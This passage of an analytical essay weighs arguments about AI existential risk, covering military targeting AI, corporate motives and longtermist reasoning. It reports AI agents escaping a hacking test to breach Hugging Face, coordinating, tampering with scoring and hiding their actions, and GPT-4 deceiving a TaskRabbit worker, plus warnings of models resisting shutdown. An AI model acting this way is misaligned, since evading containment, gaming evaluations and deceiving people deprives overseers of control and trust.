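Ord's low figure for nuclear war is the chance that humanity never recovers from one, not the chance that one happens. A war that killed hundreds of millions could still leave survivors able to rebuild. A danger can therefore rank first by the number of people it has killed or may soon kill, but much lower by the chance that it ends humanity's prospects. Ord also put the combined risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at only about 1 in 10,000. He therefore agreed that humanity creates its own gravest dangers, and he counted AI among them.

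These estimates are dated and don't establish how the same risks compare at the end of 2026. One philosopher made them by judgement, as rough orders of magnitude, before ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the lapse of New START. They do show that a careful writer could take human destructiveness very seriously and still rank the risk from AI highest.

### Lavender and the school in Minab

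In the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (September 2026), Michael Hiltzik made the causal claim that everything people attribute to an AI system "boils down at some level to human activity". He cited a RAND Corporation study, which concluded that all the routes to extinction it examined would require human action. On this view, the machines remain under the control of handlers who encouraged their behaviour and then stopped watching.

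Military AI is the most obvious example. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* draws on a 2024 report by Yuval Abraham in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. According to Abraham, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to produce lists of people to kill in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Another system tracked when the men on the lists went home, and the military then bombed many of them there, usually at night, with their families.

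Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, and that the military knew roughly one in ten was a mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the officers' account is right, commanders knowingly accepted the software's errors and chose to bomb family homes. The Nation concludes that the real threat from AI is "the way it amplifies the worst tendencies of humankind". But if AI amplifies those tendencies, the software adds to the harm. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could approve 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. Analysts building each case by hand would have needed far longer, which might well have slowed the killing.

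The strike on a school in Iran is harder to interpret. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hiltzik writes that the military relied on AI to identify the school as a target, a stronger claim than the published evidence supports.

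The school hit in the Minab strike stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) explains that an American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. Albergotti thought AI would probably have avoided the mistake, since even Iranian business listings showed the school.

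Accounts of the Pentagon's internal inquiry, which Bloomberg obtained later, give AI a larger role. The American military was using Maven, a Palantir program that combines satellite images and other intelligence. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that officials said Maven helped them identify priority targets and choose weapons. According to Hindustan Times' summary of Bloomberg's report, *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The officials also pointed to cuts in staff who work to protect civilians, and to the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to confirm targets.

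These accounts are compatible, since some people let a record go out of date and others relied on software to catch the error. Nobody has shown that a machine decided to bomb a school. But American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the head of US Central Command said that AI tools had cut work from hours or days to seconds. At that pace, reviewers had less chance of catching a mistake that had been in the files for years.

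So the causal claim is right about responsibility in both cases. No commander should escape blame because a program suggested the target. To judge whether the program also changed what happened, we have to ask what the same people would have done without it. In Gaza they would probably have worked through fewer names, but in Minab they might have bombed the school anyway, because the false record was older than the software.

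### The Hugging Face breach

An AI *agent* is a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents for hacking ability when they got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The testers had meant each agent to work alone, but hundreds of agents took part in the break-in.

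Many experts blamed the testers. Cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the system had "not gone rogue", because it did what OpenAI had asked, though it cheated to do it. In a passage Hiltzik quotes, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed "the humans who failed at engineering safe testing conditions".

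*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a legal argument. OpenAI had deliberately loosened its rules for some of the tests. Its staff saw the first signs of trouble in late May, about nine weeks before they shut the research models down, and restarted the tests after a serious alert in early July. The article treats this as an ordinary failure of safeguards, for which the law can hold a company to account.

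A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating. Nguyen and colleagues warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did will help OpenAI present the harm as unforeseeable. They want investigators to begin with what managers knew and decided.

Others took the breach as evidence that AI is becoming hard to control. OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Investigators from two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents had got round their constraints, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. Some of the tasks were practically impossible as OpenAI had set them, so the agents looked for other ways to succeed. Some agents tried to interfere with the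 scoring, and others explored ways to hide what they were doing.

OpenAI's description deserves some suspicion, because a company that faces lawsuits has an obvious reason to prefer the word "rogue". The outside investigators had less reason to exaggerate. Their findings don't conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues, because careless managers can be fully to blame for an accident that also reveals something new about the technology. Managers set the goals and loosened the rules, but nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target or told the agents to cooperate.

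Woodward's description is also less comforting than it sounds, because Bostrom never supposed that a machine must rebel to be dangerous. The AI in the coffin example does what someone asked, but in a way nobody wanted. The agents in OpenAI's tests did something similar on a much smaller scale.

The breach is much weaker evidence that people can't stop such systems. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that these agents were beyond control, and OpenAI shut them down once it decided to, although it found one version still running days later. Managers who carried on despite warnings caused most of the delay. A system that could resist shutdown would pose a different problem, and we can learn little from this episode about how near one is.

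### Testing the human frailty argument

The practical claim is the one that would change priorities, and Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, have given it its most careful statement. They call it the argument from human frailty. By "frailties" they mean the ordinary limitations of people and organisations, which include ignorance and bias as well as selfishness and recklessness. An engineer who trains a model on bad data shows frailty, and so does a legislator who serves a donor. In slightly simpler words, their reconstruction runs:

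1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If that is so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the frailties concerned.
3. Therefore people can reduce existential risk from AI by reducing those frailties.
4. People have good reasons to reduce those frailties anyway, whatever they think about extinction.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

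The premises logically imply that there is little need to spend much on such scenarios, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a false premise.

Human frailty may not always be involved. Swoboda and colleagues imagine researchers who work separately and do nothing wrong, but whose results become dangerous when someone combines them. AI systems could also do some of the research, in which case humans wouldn't directly make some of the fateful decisions.

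Competition is another example. Suppose two companies both want to slow down, but either would lose its customers if it slowed alone. Each has a sensible reason to hurry, and together they create a danger neither wants. Coxon described something close to this at Anthropic.

A defender of the argument can answer that carelessly combining results, delegating research to machines and failing to cooperate are all human frailties, the last a collective one. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this answer has some merit, but object that if every accident counts as human frailty once we trace it back far enough, the premise is true of all technology and we learn nothing about AI from it. The advice to "reduce human frailty" would then cover everything from teaching engineers ethics to banning superintelligence. To make the advice useful, the argument's defenders have to say which frailties they mean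 and how to reduce them.

**Can people reduce the frailties enough?** Even if frailty is necessary for disaster, it may not be the easiest thing to remove. House fires need oxygen, but people prevent them with better wiring and flame-resistant furniture. Swoboda and colleagues mention research suggesting that people's physical and mental limits prevent them from adequately monitoring a highly capable AI. They also note that leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun judge the risk so differently that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. If experts can be that wrong, we can't count on human judgement to improve in time.

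The response to the Minab strike is also discouraging, given that the failures were familiar and people had strong reasons to correct them. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and accountability in the American military, and a UN-backed mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. By October, according to officials, the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but The Straits Times reported that the defence secretary's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November elections.

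The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a deeper reason for doubt in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In some systems, the parts interact in ways their designers didn't foresee, and too quickly for operators to step in. Perrow called the resulting failures "normal accidents" because even flawless management could not prevent all of them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies this idea to the Hugging Face breach. The idea fits only in part, since OpenAI's management was far from flawless, but better managers would still have faced agents that cooperated in unplanned ways.

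The foundation concludes that accidents like the Morris worm teach people how to prepare for deliberate attacks. In 1988 the worm, a student's experimental program, disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet, and the shock led to the first computer emergency response team. But people have to survive an accident to learn from it, and Swoboda and colleagues observe that if superintelligence does pose an existential risk, humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Perrow himself concluded that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies, which means changing the machines as well as the people who run them.

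Almost everyone can accept the premise that there are reasons besides extinction risk to reduce the frailties. Even if the chance of extinction is zero, the Pentagon should connect its databases and OpenAI should act on its alarms, because these reforms would save lives and prevent crimes.

The weakest step in the argument is the conclusion that addressing human failings leaves little need for anything else. A government can pay to retrain its targeting staff and also pay researchers to study loss of control. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, anyone who thinks it can't afford both would have to show that. States already spend heavily on courts, police and military discipline, while few people work on loss of control, so the next dollar might achieve more if spent on loss of control, even if human failings cause most of the harm.

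The two kinds of work are also hard to separate. People often have to study a dangerous scenario to learn which human weaknesses matter in it. Even a conscientious manager who doesn't know that agents can cooperate may dismiss the first signs of it. METR and Redwood Research learned something about this by examining what the agents did, and a general call for more care would not have revealed it.

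A more modest version of the argument survives, which is that much of the risk from AI arises through familiar human failings and that reducing these is worthwhile on any view. Swoboda and colleagues accept this. The Nation emphasises human cruelty, but it also describes AI as the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons. It calls for governments to nationalise the companies and set up an international system against proliferation, which would restrict the machines as well as the people who use them.

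### How many people a catastrophe needs

The historical claim also leaves out how people have restrained each other. Mass killing has usually needed many participants. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Tyrants also depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

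People have sometimes protected against the errors of machines. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An assessment of the danger people pose should count the disasters they have prevented as well as those they have caused. If a government replaces its soldiers and watch officers with software, it removes some human error and malice, but it also loses people who might have refused to act.

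For small groups, the obstacle has more often been a lack of skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, yet its 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground killed fewer than 20 people. Swoboda and colleagues describe how AI could make expert knowledge of dangerous chemicals and viruses easier to obtain. In 2022 researchers showed that a system for designing medicines could instead propose thousands of potential chemical weapons. A design is still a long way from a working weapon, and the RAND study stressed how much an attacker would have to overcome.

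When one person is enough to cause a catastrophe, controlling the means or making attempts fail helps more than improving people's character. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people had the means to attempt a catastrophic attack, and that each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one of them tried would be 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A moral reform that halved each person's chance of trying would be an astonishing success, but it would lower the overall chance only to about 39%. Reducing the number of people with the means to a thousand would lower it to about 0.1%.

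Narayanan and Kapoor's policy of resilience aims to reform institutions so that attempted attacks fail. To that extent, the practical case for reforming institutions holds up against terrorists. It is harder to apply to a ruler whose police and army are mostly software. Albergotti found no sign that the American military or Palantir wants to remove people from targeting decisions altogether. If some government did, its citizens would have to put limits on it beforehand, because later there might be too few soldiers left to refuse an order.

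## The criticism of the "killer AI" story and of those who tell it

Many critics of the "killer AI" story ask where it comes from, why journalists believe the people who tell it, and who makes money from it, rather than whether AI will kill anyone. If these critics are right, the warnings of September 2026 deserved less attention than they got, whatever the true chance of a catastrophe.

### An old plot

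Stories about machines wiping out humanity predate the electronic computer by decades. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", mass-produced artificial workers rebel and exterminate their makers. An essay in Prospect traces the idea back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) and forward to Skynet, the murderous computer in the Terminator films. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that scientists who speak earnestly of thinking machines rely on an audience that already knows such stories. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes several generations of engineers who themselves took ideas from novelists such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke.

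A prediction isn't false just because it appeared first in fiction. H. G. Wells described "atomic bombs" in *The World Set Free* (1914). The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, and a year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. The novel wasn't evidence for or against the bomb working, so physicists had to find that out by other means.

The modern argument also differs from most of the fiction. Čapek's robots come to despise their masters and rebel after a scientist makes them more like people, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require AI to hate anyone. Skynet is a closer match, because in *Terminator 2* it starts a nuclear war when its operators try to switch it off. Researchers also worry that AI will resist shutdown, but their reason is Bostrom's point that survival helps with almost any goal, which doesn't depend on the film.

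The criticism is stronger when it concerns language. Saying that a model "wants" something or "escapes" suggests that it has motives like our own. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that human-like descriptions of AI were common, while discussion of the power of large technology companies was rare. Many of the papers linked loss of control to machine consciousness or self-awareness.

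A well-known story about GPT-4 shows how such language can hide the part people played. In a test before its 2023 release, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, among others, has retold this as a warning. But as Quanta Magazine (2026) points out, OpenAI's published account left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the plan was the model's.

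We can test whether a frightening claim depends on mental words by rewriting it without them. "The agents wanted to escape" might become "the agents took steps that got them past the limits of the test, probably because training had rewarded them for completing tasks". The second version is less dramatic, but it describes the same break-in at Hugging Face. Other claims can't be rewritten this way. One author whom Bareis and colleagues discuss expects AI to develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality", a prediction that depends on AI having that awareness.

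### Who counts as an expert

Most journalists took Jacob Coxon's experience of training models as a reason to believe him. The science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that they should have asked harder questions. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the Hugging Face breach, which anyone could have read about in the newspapers. Ball also complains that no one seemed curious about how Evan Hubinger had arrived at a figure above 10%.

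Bender made a similar complaint to Prospect about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argued that reporters listen in awe to people from the industry, whether they predict utopia or doom, and label everyone else "sceptics".

How much this matters depends on what exactly an insider is claiming. The claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade combines several predictions:

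- AI will soon do most of the research that improves AI.
- The resulting systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend.
- Those systems will be able to kill eight billion people.
- Governments and companies will fail to stop them in time.

People who train models for a living are well placed to judge how soon AI will automate AI research, and may have seen unpublished results. They also know something about how training goes wrong. But they have no special knowledge of epidemics, armies or parliaments, on which the last two predictions mostly depend. An insider's overall probability therefore mixes expert judgement with an educated guess, and a listener can't tell how much of each it contains.

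The same standard applies to the critics. A linguist knows more about what language models do with text than about how soon they will be running a laboratory. Bender reasonably asks for "many different kinds of expertise", which would include the engineers' expertise.

Ball's argument against Geoffrey Hinton is weaker. Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work behind modern AI, told the BBC that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable". Ball replies that Hinton also holds views about AI and consciousness that make cognitive scientists despair. That is a fair reason not to treat a Nobel laureate as an authority on every subject, but it doesn't weaken the forecast, because a system needn't be conscious to pursue a harmful goal.

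### Two theories about the companies' motives

The accusation that companies profit from fear comes from both the left and the right, in versions that partly contradict each other.

Critics on the left see the story as advertising. A company that says its product might end civilisation also implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers may mainly notice the claim of power. Bender told the BBC that such warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Paris Marx, the Canadian host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, compared the September warnings to the plot of a science fiction blockbuster and told readers not to assume that the industry was a trustworthy narrator. On this view, the warnings help companies avoid regulation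 by distracting the public from polluting data centres and badly paid workers.

The left isn't united on this. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) accepts that AI poses major threats, including security dangers, and concludes that managing them requires confronting the industry's concentrated power. Socialists who reason this way can treat the danger as another argument against the companies.

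Critics on the right say AI companies want regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. A large company might welcome a law that imposes fixed costs, because they hurt smaller rivals more. If a law requires a $5 million safety audit, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, a 2025 profile of Anthropic's chief executive, reports that some people in Silicon Valley think he wants to slow AI progress and "shut out the competition". Amodei told CBS, in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, that his concerns were genuine and that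 people could already verify some of what he said.

So the left's version predicts that companies will talk about extinction while fighting regulation, and the right's version predicts that they will talk about extinction to get regulation. The companies' lobbying gives some evidence about which is true.

### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI fits the left's version better. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the most capable models, and two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In June *TIME* published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as its own as "high risk". In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill that Bareis and colleagues say would have required safety testing and made developers legally liable. OpenAI, Google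 and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the federal government to shield AI companies from state laws altogether.

Anthropic's record is mixed. It objected to the first drafts of SB 1047, and after amendments its leaders wrote only that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and that September the company endorsed SB 53, a narrower California transparency law. This looks more like the strategy Sacks described. But the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which exempts start-ups, so the law is poorly suited to shutting them out.

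Some of Anthropic's harshest critics instead accuse it of resisting regulation. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, relays the charge that the company claimed to favour strong oversight while lobbying against independent agencies, whistleblower protections and penalties for dangerous conduct that has not yet caused harm. If that is right, Anthropic wanted some regulation but less than many people who fear extinction want, roughly as one would expect of a company with both safety concerns and a business to protect.

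The companies and their leaders also took opposite sides in the 2026 elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen backed Leading the Future, a campaign network that wanted light federal rules. Amodei gave $1 million to its rival, Public First, which wanted stricter ones. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. Anthropic itself gave $20 million to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went to elections, though such a gift may free other money for campaigning.

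The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million that they spent on the primary. Leading the Future paid to defeat Bores, and he lost. Brockman then backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

This spending is hard to reconcile with an industry-wide plan to win burdensome rules by frightening people, because OpenAI's president and several of its investors paid to keep the rules light. A narrower suspicion remains, that Anthropic is using the political fight to gain an advantage over its competitors. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the researcher Molly White as saying the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Fortune (2026) judged that a patchwork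 of state laws would favour Anthropic's side and that a slow Congress would favour the other. But according to an article reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, Public First's non-profit arm says it has also received money from employees of OpenAI and Google. Those employees have no obvious reason to help Anthropic beat their own employers.

Not all powerful people in AI advertise the danger. Obsolete's *My Cover Story in Jacobin* reports that Google's co-founder Larry Page has called efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has said that "we should not resist succession" by machines. Readers may find their lack of concern more alarming than Amodei's worry.

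### Fear in the share prospectus

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have accused Anthropic in particular of "doom marketing". Anthropic's stock market listing offers a partial test of this accusation, because the company had to describe its products to potential shareholders.

Anthropic devoted 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights warnings that models could "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Anthropic's warning about extinction is conditional. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the company says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential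 risks to humanity" if people develop and run it without enough safeguards and oversight.

Both sides could quote this disclosure, but it is weak evidence for either. American law requires companies to disclose what might hurt their investors, and lawyers prefer to list too many risks rather than too few, because shareholders would struggle to sue over a loss the company had warned about. A company might well include the sentence even if it privately thought extinction absurd.

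The passages on public opinion are more informative. Anthropic tells investors that a serious accident with anybody's AI could cause a "public backlash" and sweeping regulation that would damage its business. It also lists opposition to data centres as a risk. The company would have less need to warn shareholders about fear if fear were simply good advertising. Sledge found that the AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending during the campaign into contested general election races, and observers thought the networks had noticed how unpopular they were. One observer, Rick Claypool of the campaign group Public Citizen, blamed their unpopularity on data centres and AI systems that "will automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

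But fear of AI can attract customers even if it repels voters. The same Boston 25 News report calls the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential, in some ways, Anthropic's "main selling point", because the company seeks business customers by presenting itself as the careful AI developer. That pitch works only if buyers think AI carries risks.

The warnings didn't put investors off. On 18 November, ten weeks after Coxon's thread, Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders were selling 980 million shares at $83 each, for about $81 billion. In *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Revell (2026) reported that it was the biggest listing in history. We can't conclude that the warnings helped, because Anthropic's sales had been growing extremely fast and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched if Coxon had stayed in his job.

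Critics also point to what Anthropic did as its value rose. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* (2026) recounts that in February the company raised $30 billion and removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. In June it suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided other developers agreed. This behaviour is consistent with cynicism, but also with a sincere belief that the danger is real and that rivals would carry on regardless. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic speaking in a personal capacity, said developers believed AI could cause human extinction and pressed on partly because of commercial pressure. On his account, money is a better explanation for developers' continued work on AI than for their warnings about it.

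### What a motive can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from, or because someone gains by it, is the *genetic fallacy*. Umbrella sellers profit from forecasts of rain, but that doesn't make the forecasts wrong. New Lines Magazine published a history of the online subculture in which much of the thinking about AI doom developed. The history includes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 122-chapter work of Harry Potter fan fiction, but the writer adds that none of this is a reason to dismiss him.

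A motive does matter when we rely on someone's word, because it can change how much more likely they are to give a warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and then hears a warning from an expert. If the expert would give that warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, the warning is four times more likely if the danger is real. The odds become 4 to 19, or about 17%. Now suppose the expert owns shares that rise with public alarm, and would give the warning 60% of the time even if the danger weren't real. The odds become 1.33 to 19, or about 7%. If the expert were equally likely to give the warning either way, the reader's estimate would stay at 5%.

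If an expert profits from warning about extinction from AI, that can cancel the warning's value as evidence, but it doesn't give us reason to think extinction less likely than we did before the warning. It would do that only if the expert were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. Critics who go from "they profit from saying it" to "it is nonsense" have not shown this.

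By the same reasoning, a warning deserves more weight when the speaker gives something up to make it. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He risked losing shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later let him keep them. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Yoshua Bengio has spent his career mainly in universities. In 1951, when there was no AI industry to promote, Alan Turing said in a lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

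People who gain nothing can still be wrong. Ball thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere but their warnings baseless. Sincerity is a defense against the charge of salesmanship, but not against the complaint about expertise.

The cultural criticism also has a legitimate use here. If a hundred people read the same novels and the same book by Bostrom, then went to work in the same few buildings, their agreement is closer to one independent judgment than to a hundred. This is a reason to be cautious about counting signatures on an open letter, including those of people with no financial stake in AI.

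None of these reasons for discounting a claim apply to evidence that others can check. When METR and Redwood Research described how OpenAI's agents had got round their restrictions, readers didn't have to trust OpenAI's choice of adjective. But listeners can judge a bare probability only by judging the person who gives it. If an interviewer had asked Hubinger how he got from today's models to more than 10%, viewers could have assessed his reasoning instead of relying on his job title.

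## The longtermist argument for putting extinction first

Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% would make extinction risk urgent for almost anyone who believed it. Longtermists can put extinction first even if the probability is far smaller, because they count the people who might live in the future as well as those a catastrophe would kill. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on trusting estimates from anyone at an AI company.

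### Parfit's three outcomes

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the argument its best-known starting point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the first war, which would kill about 7.9 billion people at today's population. The second war would kill only about 80 million more, but Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, so killing everyone would also prevent almost all the history people might have had.

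In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom quotes Parfit's passage and adds that the two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu hardly show on a graph of world population. Humanity kept growing through all of them, but it could not recover from extinction. Parfit's comparison assumes that the surviving 1% could rebuild. If they couldn't, the war they survived would also be an existential catastrophe.

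### The premises

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill bases longtermism on three premises: future people count as much as people alive today, there could be a vast number of them, and we can predictably affect their lives.

MacAskill supports equal treatment with the example of a hiker who leaves broken glass on a path, where a child later cuts herself. It makes no moral difference whether the child comes along next week or in a hundred years. Longtermists therefore refuse to discount well-being merely because it comes later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life a thousand years from now would count about 1/21,000 as much as a life today, and the argument would fail. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) points out that nearly all moral philosophers and many economists reject such discounting.

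The broken glass example doesn't settle the question of extinction, because the child will exist whatever the hiker does. To count the lives that extinction would prevent, longtermists usually add that it is good when happy people come into existence. Bostrom assumes this when he gives a life the same value whether or not the person exists yet. People who hold a *person-affecting view* reject the assumption. On their view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

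Estimates of the number of future people vary enormously. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years. If humanity lasted another million, with 10 billion people living in each century, there would be 10^14 (100 trillion) future people. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a very cautious figure because it ignores the possibility that people will settle space or that computers will have conscious minds. If both happened, the Milky Way alone might hold 10^45 lives over time.

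The chance of a very large future population affects the expected number of future people far more than the chance of a small one. A 50% chance that nobody will live after us only halves the expected number, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years multiplies the cautious figure by about 100. For this reason, Greaves and MacAskill consider 10^24 the lowest reasonable estimate, though they also work through their argument with 10^18 and 10^14.

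The claim that we can predictably affect the far future is perhaps the hardest to believe, since the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world can enter *persistent states*, conditions that last an extremely long time. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Someone who makes extinction less likely this century changes the far future without needing to foresee what people will do in it.

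The longtermist argument works only if humanity would last long after surviving this century, and Toby Ord gave a reason to expect that in *The Precipice*. He thinks humanity entered a uniquely dangerous period when it built nuclear weapons. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he compared it to a narrow ledge that people have to cross. He put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. If every later century were as dangerous, humanity could expect to survive only about five more, so getting through this one would gain relatively little. Ord thinks people can make the world much safer once they get through this period, in which case surviving this century could secure a very long future.

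### Bostrom's sums

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) opens with an apparent argument for settling space quickly. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains roughly 10^13 stars. If an average star could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once. Each century of delay in settling it would therefore prevent about 10^23 possible lives, or more than ten trillion every second.

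But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If people could use the stars for a billion years, they would lose 1% of that time by arriving 10 million years late. A one-percentage-point risk of never arriving carries the same expected loss. At that rate, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it reduced existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom wrote that for standard utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He added that those who count only people alive now would also have to consider how many of them would die during the delay.

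Bostrom's 2013 article makes the same case without any space travel. A billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years would have 10^18 years of life between them, enough for 10^16 lives of 100 years each. Now suppose a project reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-6 × 10^-2, or 10^-8. The expected number of lives it saves is:

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8

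That is an expected 100 million lives, a hundred times as many as would be saved by a project certain to save a million. The first project will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, so its expected value comes entirely from the tiny chance that it prevents extinction.

The answer changes in proportion to both numbers:

| Lives at stake | Risk falls by 1 percentage point | Risk falls by 10^-8 | Risk falls by 10^-14 |
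|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 80 million | 80 | 0.00008 |
| 10^14 | 10^12 | 1 million | 1 |
| 10^16 | 10^14 | 100 million | 100 |
| 10^24 | 10^22 | 10^16 | 10 billion |

Reducing the risk of extinction by a full percentage point would be an extraordinary achievement even if only people alive today counted, but the case for a reduction of 10^-8 depends almost entirely on future people.

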